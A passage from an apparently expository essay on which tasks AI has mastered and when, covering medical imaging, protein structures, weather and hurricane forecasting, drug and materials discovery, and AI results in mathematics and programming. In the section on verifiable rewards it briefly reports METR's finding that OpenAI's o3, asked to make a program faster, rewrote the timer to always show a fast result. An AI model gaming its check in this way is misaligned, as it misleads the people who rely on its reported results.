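| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI support also cut the number of readings by 44%. Extra detections can be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, so the cancers that appear between screenings are a stricter test. There were fewer of these cancers with AI, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The trial shows that screening with AI is no worse on that measure, but not that AI beats the best radiologists, because a radiologist still read every examination.

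It also covers one question about one kind of image. A radiologist's job includes checking many kinds of scan for findings nobody asked about, comparing them with earlier scans and the patient's history, advising other doctors and performing procedures such as biopsies. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto group had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. His prediction was roughly right for particular tasks but not for the whole job, and hospitals still train radiologists.

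### General-purpose models as expert readers

General-purpose models could in principle cover more of that job, because one model accepts any image and any question, but they did poorly on hard cases in 2025. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested models and radiologists on 50 difficult cases. Certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model, 30%. Those models are now more than a year old, and within months Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed the trainees by getting about half the cases right.

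The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) still describes open and general-purpose models as tending to fail on complex cases because they lack detailed radiological knowledge. The company behind the report is promoting a specialised rival, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

ImageNet, an archive of everyday photographs, gives a cleaner comparison. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. With corrected labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 77.6% right, against 91.4% for EVA-02, a specialised network. But on single-label images where the old label was wrong, GPT-5.4 scored 46% and EVA-02 only 36%. When the researchers cropped the pictures tightly around single objects, EVA-02's accuracy fell by 33.5 points and that of Google's general-purpose Gemma 4 by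 15.7. Specialised networks seem to do better partly by fitting their archive closely, including its conventions and some of its errors.

### The first success and how long it lasted

The dates for perception are less settled than those for games.

| Task | Earliest claimed date | Defensible date |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 2015 | After 2020, year unclear |
| Switchboard conversations | 2016 | None yet; level with the best transcriber in 2017 |
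| Diabetic eye disease | 2016 | None; level with specialists |
| Mammograms | 2020 | None; level with two radiologists in 2023 |

Stationarity affected both when AI first succeeded and how well that success lasted, though the evidence is stronger for the second. All four tasks involve patterns that change slowly, so comparing them cannot show whether faster change would have delayed the first success. The best evidence that it would comes from 2017, when one system came close to the best transcriber on the familiar speech of Switchboard but was far behind on the unfamiliar speech of CallHome. The early successes came on tests that closely matched the archives, and a forecaster who asked only whether a large archive existed would have been about right on the date of the first claim.

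The fresh ImageNet photographs and the new eye scanner show how easily a change in conditions can reduce such a lead. But in each case the new conditions were stable, so more data could restore performance. The eye hospital needed only a small set of scans, while much of the recovery on photographs came from web-scale archives.

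## Testing clear scores and past records: natural science

In natural science, labels often come from measurement rather than human judgement, as with the biopsy results for skin cancer. AI has had some of its clearest successes outside games on two such problems, predicting protein shapes and the weather.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work on proteins. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he gave three conditions that make a problem suitable for AI: a massive space of possible combinations, a clear measure to optimise, and either lots of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. His list adds the size of the space and the stored archive to the five features, but leaves out how quickly a score arrives and whether the domain is changing.

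Hassabis drew up the list after his successes, so it was bound to fit them. DeepMind also uses it to choose what to work on, as he explains in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), and the problems it works on are more likely to be solved. Results since the lecture are a fairer test, especially in hurricane forecasting, drugs and materials.

The condition that a problem have many possible combinations probably does little to separate easy problems from hard ones. There are about $10^{35}$ ways to pick 20 shares out of 500, but that has not made stock picking well suited to AI. The other two conditions account for most of the difference.

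### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Hassabis estimates that a typical protein could fold into about $10^{300}$ shapes, and says that finding the real one by experiment can take years. Even so, laboratories had collected about 170,000 structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, by the time DeepMind trained its program AlphaFold 2.

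The score came from CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures. Nobody can tune a program to answers that nobody has published, which makes CASP a cleaner test than ImageNet. Its main measure is the global distance test:

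$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within $d$ ångströms of their measured position. One ångström is roughly the width of an atom. A prediction with 70% of its amino acids within one ångström, 90% within two, 96% within four and all of them within eight scores 89. The organisers informally treated a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory measurement.

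For a decade up to 2016, the best team's median score on the hardest proteins was around 40 or lower. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median score across all the proteins was 92.4, and its typical error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

AlphaFold 2 starts by looking up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with patterns learned from the archive to propose a structure, then refines it over several passes. AlphaFold 2 therefore never searches the $10^{300}$ shapes one by one.

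The experts AlphaFold beat were other prediction groups, many of which combined software with long experience of proteins. It could at best match the laboratory scientists, because predictions were scored against their measurements, though it took minutes instead of months or years. If "experts" means the prediction groups, 2020 is both the earliest claimed date for AI surpassing them and a defensible one.

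### Unfamiliar molecules

The physics of protein folding does not change from year to year, so the risk is that AlphaFold will be less accurate on types of molecule that its data barely covers. DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2021 that accuracy dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

Some proteins switch between two shapes. In a 2024 *Nature Communications* paper, Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues tested several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3 on such proteins. The programs found both shapes for 35% of the proteins that were probably in their training data, but for only one of seven that were not. The team concluded that some of the successes came from memorizing training data rather than learning the physics.

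RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, is a better test of how much the archive matters, because it has a similar score and the same contest as proteins, but structures of RNA alone make up only about 1% of the Protein Data Bank. In the 2022 contest, the leading groups on RNA did not use deep learning. DeepMind tested AlphaFold 3 on the same molecules in 2024, four years after AlphaFold 2's success with proteins, and reported that it still fell short of the best entry, which had help from human experts. These results are at least two years old, and the gap may have closed since.

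### Weather forecasts and physics programs

Since the 1950s, weather services have made forecasts by using large computers to solve equations for the motion of the air. Human forecasters have mostly interpreted the output. AI weather models therefore had to beat physics programs, and they are usually compared with the one run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

ECMWF also supplied the archive, called ERA5. It is a *reanalysis*, which combines decades of observations with a physics program that fills the gaps between them to produce a complete hourly record of the atmosphere. The AI models therefore learned from data produced partly by a physics simulation. Most of them still need a physics-based system to work out the current state of the atmosphere before they can make a forecast, as Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform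 numerical weather prediction models*.

GraphCast, which DeepMind published in *Science* in 2023, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. It repeats this step 40 times, using each prediction as input to the next, to produce a ten-day forecast. DeepMind trained it on weather records from 1979 to 2017 to reduce the squared error of its predictions. GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's best single forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time, and took under a minute to run.

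ECMWF put its own AI system, AIFS, into regular service in February 2025 and that July added an *ensemble* version, which produces a range of possible forecasts. When the second version of the ensemble went live on 12 May 2026, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and other outside models. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), on DeepMind's latest model, reports that the model beat ECMWF's AI ensemble by roughly 10% on upper-air variables in the first forecast week, in a live comparison in July and August 2026.

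ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS had errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics program for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. But when Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared the two ensembles' wind forecasts with readings from 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025, the physics program was clearly better at every lead time. Standard statistical corrections removed much of the gap, and the remaining difference was mainly at short range. AIFS's coarser grid, about 30 kilometres against 9 for the physics program, may be part of the reason, since wind at a station depends on local terrain.

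### Hurricane forecasters

Hurricane forecasting allows a direct comparison between AI and human experts. Every six hours, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issue an official forecast of a storm's path and strength. After the season, the centre checks each forecast against its best reconstruction of what the storm did.

In the 2025 Atlantic season, the National Hurricane Center issued 240 forecasts, whose average position error grew from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at five days. The official forecasts beat every program except DeepMind's, which was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*). In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model did best from two to five days ahead. The human forecasters were better than the programs at predicting rapid strengthening, which is often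 the most dangerous change in a storm.

The gap had widened by 2026. Up to 6 September, the five-day position errors of DeepMind's model were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's, according to figures the meteorologist Michael Lowry published in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). The model only matched the forecasters on storm strength, and a program that blends several models and corrects their biases did better than both.

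The forecasters in this comparison could see DeepMind's output, which makes their defeat more striking. But they also avoid sudden changes between one forecast and the next, because people plan evacuations around them, and Lowry says the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for this. The 2026 figures also come mostly from the Pacific. The Atlantic had ten named storms and one hurricane that year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), and the hurricane, Isaias, came in October, after those figures ended. DeepMind's model did well on Isaias too. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that it pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the outset, while conventional models pointed to Louisiana.

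The earliest claimed date for AI surpassing human experts at forecasting a storm's track is 2025, and 2026 is a defensible date. There is no date yet for forecasting a storm's strength.

Google DeepMind trained its cyclone model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data but on records of fewer than 5,000 storms (*AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, 2026). The model seems to have learned much of what it needed from ordinary weather. Its grid squares were 28 kilometres wide. Specialists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required a much finer grid, and DeepMind says it does not fully understand why the coarser one works.

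### Warmer climates and record weather

Climate change shifts the weather away from past records, so forecasting can test whether an AI model fails in conditions unlike those it was trained on. In *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a large model only on data from 1959 to 1968, then ran it on 1969 to 2022 without updating it. The model's errors grew as surface temperatures moved further from their 1960s range.

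The team then let the model correct itself using forecasts whose outcomes were already known. At six hours ahead, this cut the squared error by 59% for a standard measure of pressure high in the atmosphere, 9% for temperature at about 1.5 kilometres and under 1% for wind at that height. Some of that gain is unrelated to climate, because the corrections also removed constant biases that a model trained on ten years of data would have anyway.

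Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested a larger change in climate by starting three models from simulated weather in a world 2.9°C warmer. All three still made skilful forecasts, though two drifted towards the cooler climate they had been trained on. Over a few days, air seems to move in much the same way in a warmer world.

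Record-breaking weather is a harder test because the archive contains nothing as extreme. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that GraphCast and two similar models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records were broken, and by how much, while ECMWF's physics-based model did better. They concluded that AI models could not extrapolate properly.

Two groups have since argued that the comparison was unfair. Suppose the record is 41°C, and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38°C or 42°C. A model trained to reduce squared error will forecast the average, 40°C, which is below the record even though the chance of breaking it is 50%. A single run of the physics program simulates one possible future, which is sometimes the hot one. An ensemble avoids the problem because it can give a new record a probability of 50%.

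Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts for 2022 made three days ahead. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For heat records, the Brier score of WeatherNext 2, an earlier DeepMind model, was 24% better than the physics ensemble's. Across lead times, between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than anything in the physics ensemble, against 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A statistical correction to the physics ensemble reduced its share to about the same level as WeatherNext 2's, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records.

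Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on the same year and found that the ensembles' lead on heat grew as the records became more extreme, while their lead on wind shrank. The ranking of single forecasts could also reverse when the researchers changed the dataset used as the truth, which is a reason to be wary of small differences on either side of this dispute.

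These studies show that AI models can predict a heat record. They are weaker evidence about the distant future, because 2022 was only one year after the end of WeatherNext 2's training data. In an experiment published in *PNAS* in 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all cyclones of Category 3 or stronger from one model's training data, and the model could no longer forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from a single ocean, the model kept some skill there, apparently because its training data still included similar storms from elsewhere. These results suggest that a local record may be easy to predict if the same conditions have already occurred in another place, and that a worldwide first is much harder.

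Long-range climate projections are closer to that harder case. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes AI tools that add local detail to climate simulations. Tools trained only on past conditions could underestimate future change, and adding warmer climates to the training data helped.

Changes in the input data may harm daily forecasts more than changes in the climate do. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that a model tuned on ECMWF's live data lost some skill when it started from the ERA5 archive instead. According to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, ECMWF's advisers noted in October 2025 that AIFS and several other AI systems had become slightly less accurate over 12 months. The report gives no cause. The remedy is retraining, since new data arrive much faster than the patterns shift, as they do with spam. DeepMind trained WeatherNext 3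 on data up to 30 June 2026 so that the training data would include ECMWF's latest upgrade, and began the live comparison the next day.

### Whether a drug works in patients

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs to build on AlphaFold, and said in his lecture that it aimed to cut drug discovery, the search for a promising molecule, from years to months. The molecule must then pass phase 1 trials, mainly for safety, phase 2 trials for signs of benefit, and larger phase 3 trials to confirm the benefit. The trials usually take more than six years in total, and about nine in ten candidates fail.

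Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how AI-discovered molecules had fared in clinical trials up to the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual industry rate. In phase 2, four of ten did, which is about normal. Ten is too few to be sure (the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%), but the pattern makes sense. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the body tolerates a molecule, which depends largely on chemistry, and companies have large archives of chemical data. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, which depends on human biology, and often nobody knows whether blocking a particular protein relieves a disease until patients take the drug.

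The best-known candidate is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. A phase 3 trial in this disease usually follows patients for about a year, so rentosertib is very unlikely to have won approval by late 2026.

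Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, is further along, with two successful phase 3 trials announced in December 2025. Its discoverers relied heavily on software that calculates from physics how tightly a molecule binds, so how much AI contributed is debatable. By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any AI-designed molecule.

The case of baricitinib suggests that the delay comes from the trials. In February 2020 the company BenevolentAI used its software to propose this existing arthritis drug as a treatment for Covid-19. American regulators authorised its emergency use that November. In one trial of 1,525 patients, 8% of those on the drug died within 28 days, against 13% on placebo. Doctors already knew the drug's safety record, patients were plentiful, and the outcome was clear within a month. AI only had to suggest a new use for an old drug, which is much easier than designing a new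 one, but the treatment reached patients in nine months because the feedback was fast.

### Whether a material can be made and used

Materials seem an ideal fit for Hassabis's conditions, and he names them among the problems with the right characteristics. The number of possible crystals is enormous, public archives list known ones, and a standard physics calculation estimates a crystal's energy. A crystal counts as stable if its energy is lower than that of any mixture it could break down into.

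DeepMind's GNoME project, published in *Nature* in 2023, used this calculation as its simulator. A network proposed crystals, the calculation checked them, and the results went back into the training data. The share of proposals that passed rose from under 6% to over 80%. The project listed about 380,000 new stable crystals, and other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

But calculating that a crystal is stable does not show how to make it or what it is good for. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, had reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Outside chemists reanalyzed its X-ray data in 2024 and concluded that it had not made any new material, partly because the automated analysis that gave the lab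 quick feedback had mistaken known, disordered compounds for new, ordered ones.

DeepMind's plans also suggest that laboratory work is the bottleneck. In December 2025 it announced that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026. Better robots should shorten the wait for a sample, but testing whether a battery material survives years of charging would still take a long time.

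### Stored results and new ones

Protein structure prediction confirms that stored results can replace fast feedback. Each structure took months or years of work to determine, but AlphaFold could learn from all of them in weeks. Weather forecasting has both stored results and fast feedback. GraphCast's 39 years of data contain about 57,000 states of the whole atmosphere, six hours apart, and every new forecast can be scored within days. Drug development has neither advantage. American regulators approve about 50 new drugs a year, and companies often don't publish their failures.

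| Problem | Earliest claimed date | Defensible date | Whom or what AI surpassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures of single proteins | 2020 | 2020 | Other prediction groups; level with laboratories |
| Weather up to 15 days ahead | 2023 | 2025 | Physics programs, for most variables |
| Hurricane tracks | 2025 | 2026 | Human forecasters with AI assistance |
| Benefit of a drug in patients | None | None | – |
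| New materials in use | None | None | – |

Hassabis's conditions sort these problems correctly if "a clear measure" means a measure of the outcome people care about. If it means any number a computer can calculate, such as a crystal's energy, then materials research meets the conditions, but the success they would have predicted has not happened yet. A forecaster should therefore ask how well the quickly calculated score predicts the outcome that takes longer to measure. The two are often nearly the same for mathematical proofs and computer programs that a machine can check.

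## Testing fast feedback: mathematics and programming

A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests without human help, often within seconds, so mathematics and programming are good places to test whether fast feedback predicts when AI surpasses human experts. Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy predicted in 2025 that it would, before most of the results that now test their prediction.

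### Wei's five conditions and Karpathy's three

Wei calls his law the "verifier's law" and breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. The checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check gives a graded score, which makes it easy to rank solutions.

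Most tests don't meet the fifth condition because they only mark an answer as pass or fail, but averaging over many examples gives a graded score. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key or thorough test cases. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether a checker exists and, if not, whether somebody could build one.

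In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy calls his three requirements "resettable", "efficient" and "rewardable". The two versions mostly agree. An election campaign fails both, because the result arrives months after the decisions that led to it and nobody can run the campaign again.

Wei expected AI to solve, within a few years, any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. This prediction is hard to refute, because a problem AI fails to solve may be unsolvable. A better test is whether AI masters checkable tasks before uncheckable ones of similar difficulty.

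### How a checker trains a model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and a checker gives each attempt $y_i$ a reward $r_i$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In its simplest form, training then changes the model's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$$

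Here $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability that the model produces attempt $y_i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the attempt more likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25.

Suppose a model has two approaches to a type of problem. One works 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the model picks the better one only 20% of the time, so it gets 26% of its answers right. If a single weight sets the probability of the better approach, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, then with many attempts per round the update becomes

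$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,p(1-p)(0.9-0.1)$$

With a step size of 5, three rounds of training have this effect:

| Round | Chance of picking the better approach | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 26% |
| 1 | 32% | 36% |
| 2 | 53% | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 70% |

Nobody had to tell the model which approach was better, or even that there were two.

A fast checker may not be enough. If both approaches always fail, the difference between them in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model sometimes solves, or a graded score that rates near misses above worse attempts.

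If the checker misjudges a random quarter of the answers, the difference between the two approaches shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4, and the model initially learns half as fast. Consistent mistakes are worse, because training then rewards the model for exploiting them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported an example in June 2025. When it asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, o3 rewrote the timer so that it always showed a fast result.

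### Olympiads and programming contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of the 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof had learned by reinforcement learning with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs as code. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

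At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in English within the students' time limit. A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 students also had perfect scores. Since no one can score higher than that, the olympiad can no longer show whether AI is better than the best students.

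Programming contests score each entry by running it on hidden test cases. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked around the middle of the field in online contests. At the 2025 final of the ICPC, the leading contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. A one-problem lead in one contest is weak evidence that AI is better than the best human teams, but AI systems improved quickly, from average to first in three years.

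These results fit Wei's law but are not a strong test of it, because AI was already improving quickly at contest problems when Wei wrote, and he used them as examples. Open research problems are a harder test because they have no answer key.

### Open problems in 2026

AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei cites, proposes solutions, scores them, and builds on the best. One problem it can be used on, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size, meets all five conditions. Mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight.

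The results of 2026 were much larger. In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Only one of the seven had been solved before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI fully formalized its results in Lean.

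On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. By OpenAI's own count, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after finding a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three came with Lean code.

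The model made progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. In principle, a computer can check a proof of any of the 4,000, so checkability cannot explain why the model succeeded on some and not others. Difficulty must explain most of the difference, much as the size of a game helped explain when machines mastered it.

In November the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Alpöge chose the general approach, which combined two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. By his timeline, the main ideas began to appear in early October. In August Anthropic had reported only a partial result, in which Claude raised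 the share of the relevant points proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof was released on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code with no accompanying paper. The Lean community certified it the next day, whereas human referees can take years to check a long proof. According to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), volunteers ran it through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

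In cryptography, HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key cuts an attacker's work from about $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before the model found the attack in 60 hours, with about $100,000 of usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

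Feedback in cryptography is quick but incomplete. A stolen signing key is easy to check because its signatures can be verified with the public key. Researchers usually have to estimate mathematically the computing resources needed to attack a full-size key, though they can often test the method on smaller keys.

| Task | Earliest claimed date | Defensible date |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | None; perfect scores tied the best students in 2026 | None |
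| University programming contests | 2025 | Unclear; the 2025 lead was one problem in one contest |
| Proving open conjectures | 2025, for small improvements | 2026 |
| Breaking signature schemes | 2026 | None; HAWK is a single case |

Proof checkers are much older than these results; the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on one, Automath, in 1967. Formal proof also has fixed rules, no hidden information, and an unchanging standard for what counts as a proof. Mathematics therefore had all five features for half a century before AI surpassed the experts. AI did so after the method changed, when general-purpose models learned from a huge archive of human writing, including mathematics, and then trained on checkable tasks. Fast feedback made quick progress possible once a suitable method existed, but it did not determine the timing.

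### What a proof checker leaves out

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement means what the mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because its whole numbers include zero. About 290 of OpenAI's October theorems came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

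Checking a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because Alpöge's code relied directly only on Mathlib, a library whose definitions human experts check.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions already in the literature. One of the announcements, by Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at the company, has since been deleted. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash.

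Automatic checking cannot determine whether a result is important. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort results by significance in its collection of open problems.

The checker also does not measure understanding. Alpöge released only code because the written version he generated with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for the October results. He expected some to follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas, but said people might leave that understanding to AI as well.

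### Work without an automatic test

Programming allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can run automatic tests on the same code that human experts review. The tests show whether a change fixes a fault and leaves other functions working, but not whether the code is clear, fits the rest of the project or will be easy to change later.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes written by AI for three open-source projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after criticism, so newer models that could would probably do better. But the gap is in the direction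 that Wei's law predicts, and it cannot come from a difference in the tasks, because the maintainers reviewed the same code that the tests were run on.

Choosing a research question has no automatic test. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told The Washington Post (2026) in June that the models "don't have broader agendas". He works on a problem as part of a larger programme, and he thinks models have a poor grasp of why the problem is worth solving. This is one insider's judgement from before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, but those proofs don't contradict it, because both answered questions people had posed long before. Epoch AI's graders saw a similar weakness in November 2026, when models doing Epoch's research work struggled to pick out the key findings.

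There is no comparable measurement of how often an AI chooses good questions. It may take ten years to see that a choice was good, and by then nobody can say what a different choice would have led to. The evidence that AI lags at choosing questions is therefore much weaker than the evidence on maintainable code.

### Does the law describe only what people measure?

Hard-to-check tasks rarely become popular benchmarks, as Wei concedes, so a record of solved benchmarks is weak evidence for his law.

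The 2026 results answer part of this objection. The Riemann hypothesis was not designed as an AI benchmark, and HAWK's designers were trying to make their scheme unbreakable. These cases show that AI can master very difficult checkable tasks, but they don't show that it masters uncheckable tasks more slowly. METR's review of code is better evidence for that, though it is a small study of one kind of work.

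A related objection is that AI does well on checkable tasks because laboratories train it on them. Karpathy himself has made a similar point. According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he attributes the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to what OpenAI put into the training data, and says users are "slightly at the mercy" of such choices. If so, checkability is hard to separate from developers' effort, just as game size was hard to separate from research effort in the board games.

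But laboratories choose checkable tasks largely because their method needs a checker, so their effort results partly from checkability. A forecaster can still use the law as long as that method remains dominant. If a new method learned well from slow or disputed feedback, the law could fail quickly.

### Transfer to tasks without a checker

More than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts, roughly 400, came without Lean code. A month later, Xena still mentioned no retractions other than the three withdrawn manuscripts. If most of the others are correct, the model can write sound proofs without a computer checking them, which seems to contradict the idea that AI needs a checker for each task.

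The lack of further retractions is only modest evidence of correctness, because few people can check a specialised proof and an error may go unnoticed for years. OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026. It first thought its answer to one of them was probably correct, but later accepted that it was wrong. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review.

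Better evidence comes from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026. A model found arguments for the ten results, using tokens that would cost about $2,000, and people used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. The model translated each argument into Lean only afterwards, and the arguments held up under this check. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so the paper does not show how often the model's unchecked arguments are right.

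This kind of transfer does occur, but between closely related tasks. A written proof must meet the same standard of correctness as a formal one, and writing it takes much of the same reasoning as reaching a checkable answer. Developers can also build a checker for written proofs. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and used its grades to reward another model for writing them. OpenAI has not explained in detail how it trained the model behind the October results, so that model may also have been trained with a checker for written proofs.

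Passing tests and writing maintainable code are less alike, and skill at the first has carried over less well to the second. Wei's law therefore works better for groups of related tasks than for single ones. A forecaster should ask how closely an uncheckable task resembles one a computer can check, and whether anybody could devise a closer check. For maintainable code, developers could have AI agents spend a few hours adding features to a program and measure how much the original design slowed them down. This would produce a score the same day, whereas judging maintainability now takes years. A similar test for the choice of a research question is much harder to imagine.

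## Testing changing conditions: finance

Machines took over some financial work years ago, but nobody has shown that a machine can pick investments better than the best people. Finance looks like a checkable task because a trading account gives an automatic score every day, to the cent, but jobs in finance range from having nearly all of the five features to having almost none.

### Simulated auctions

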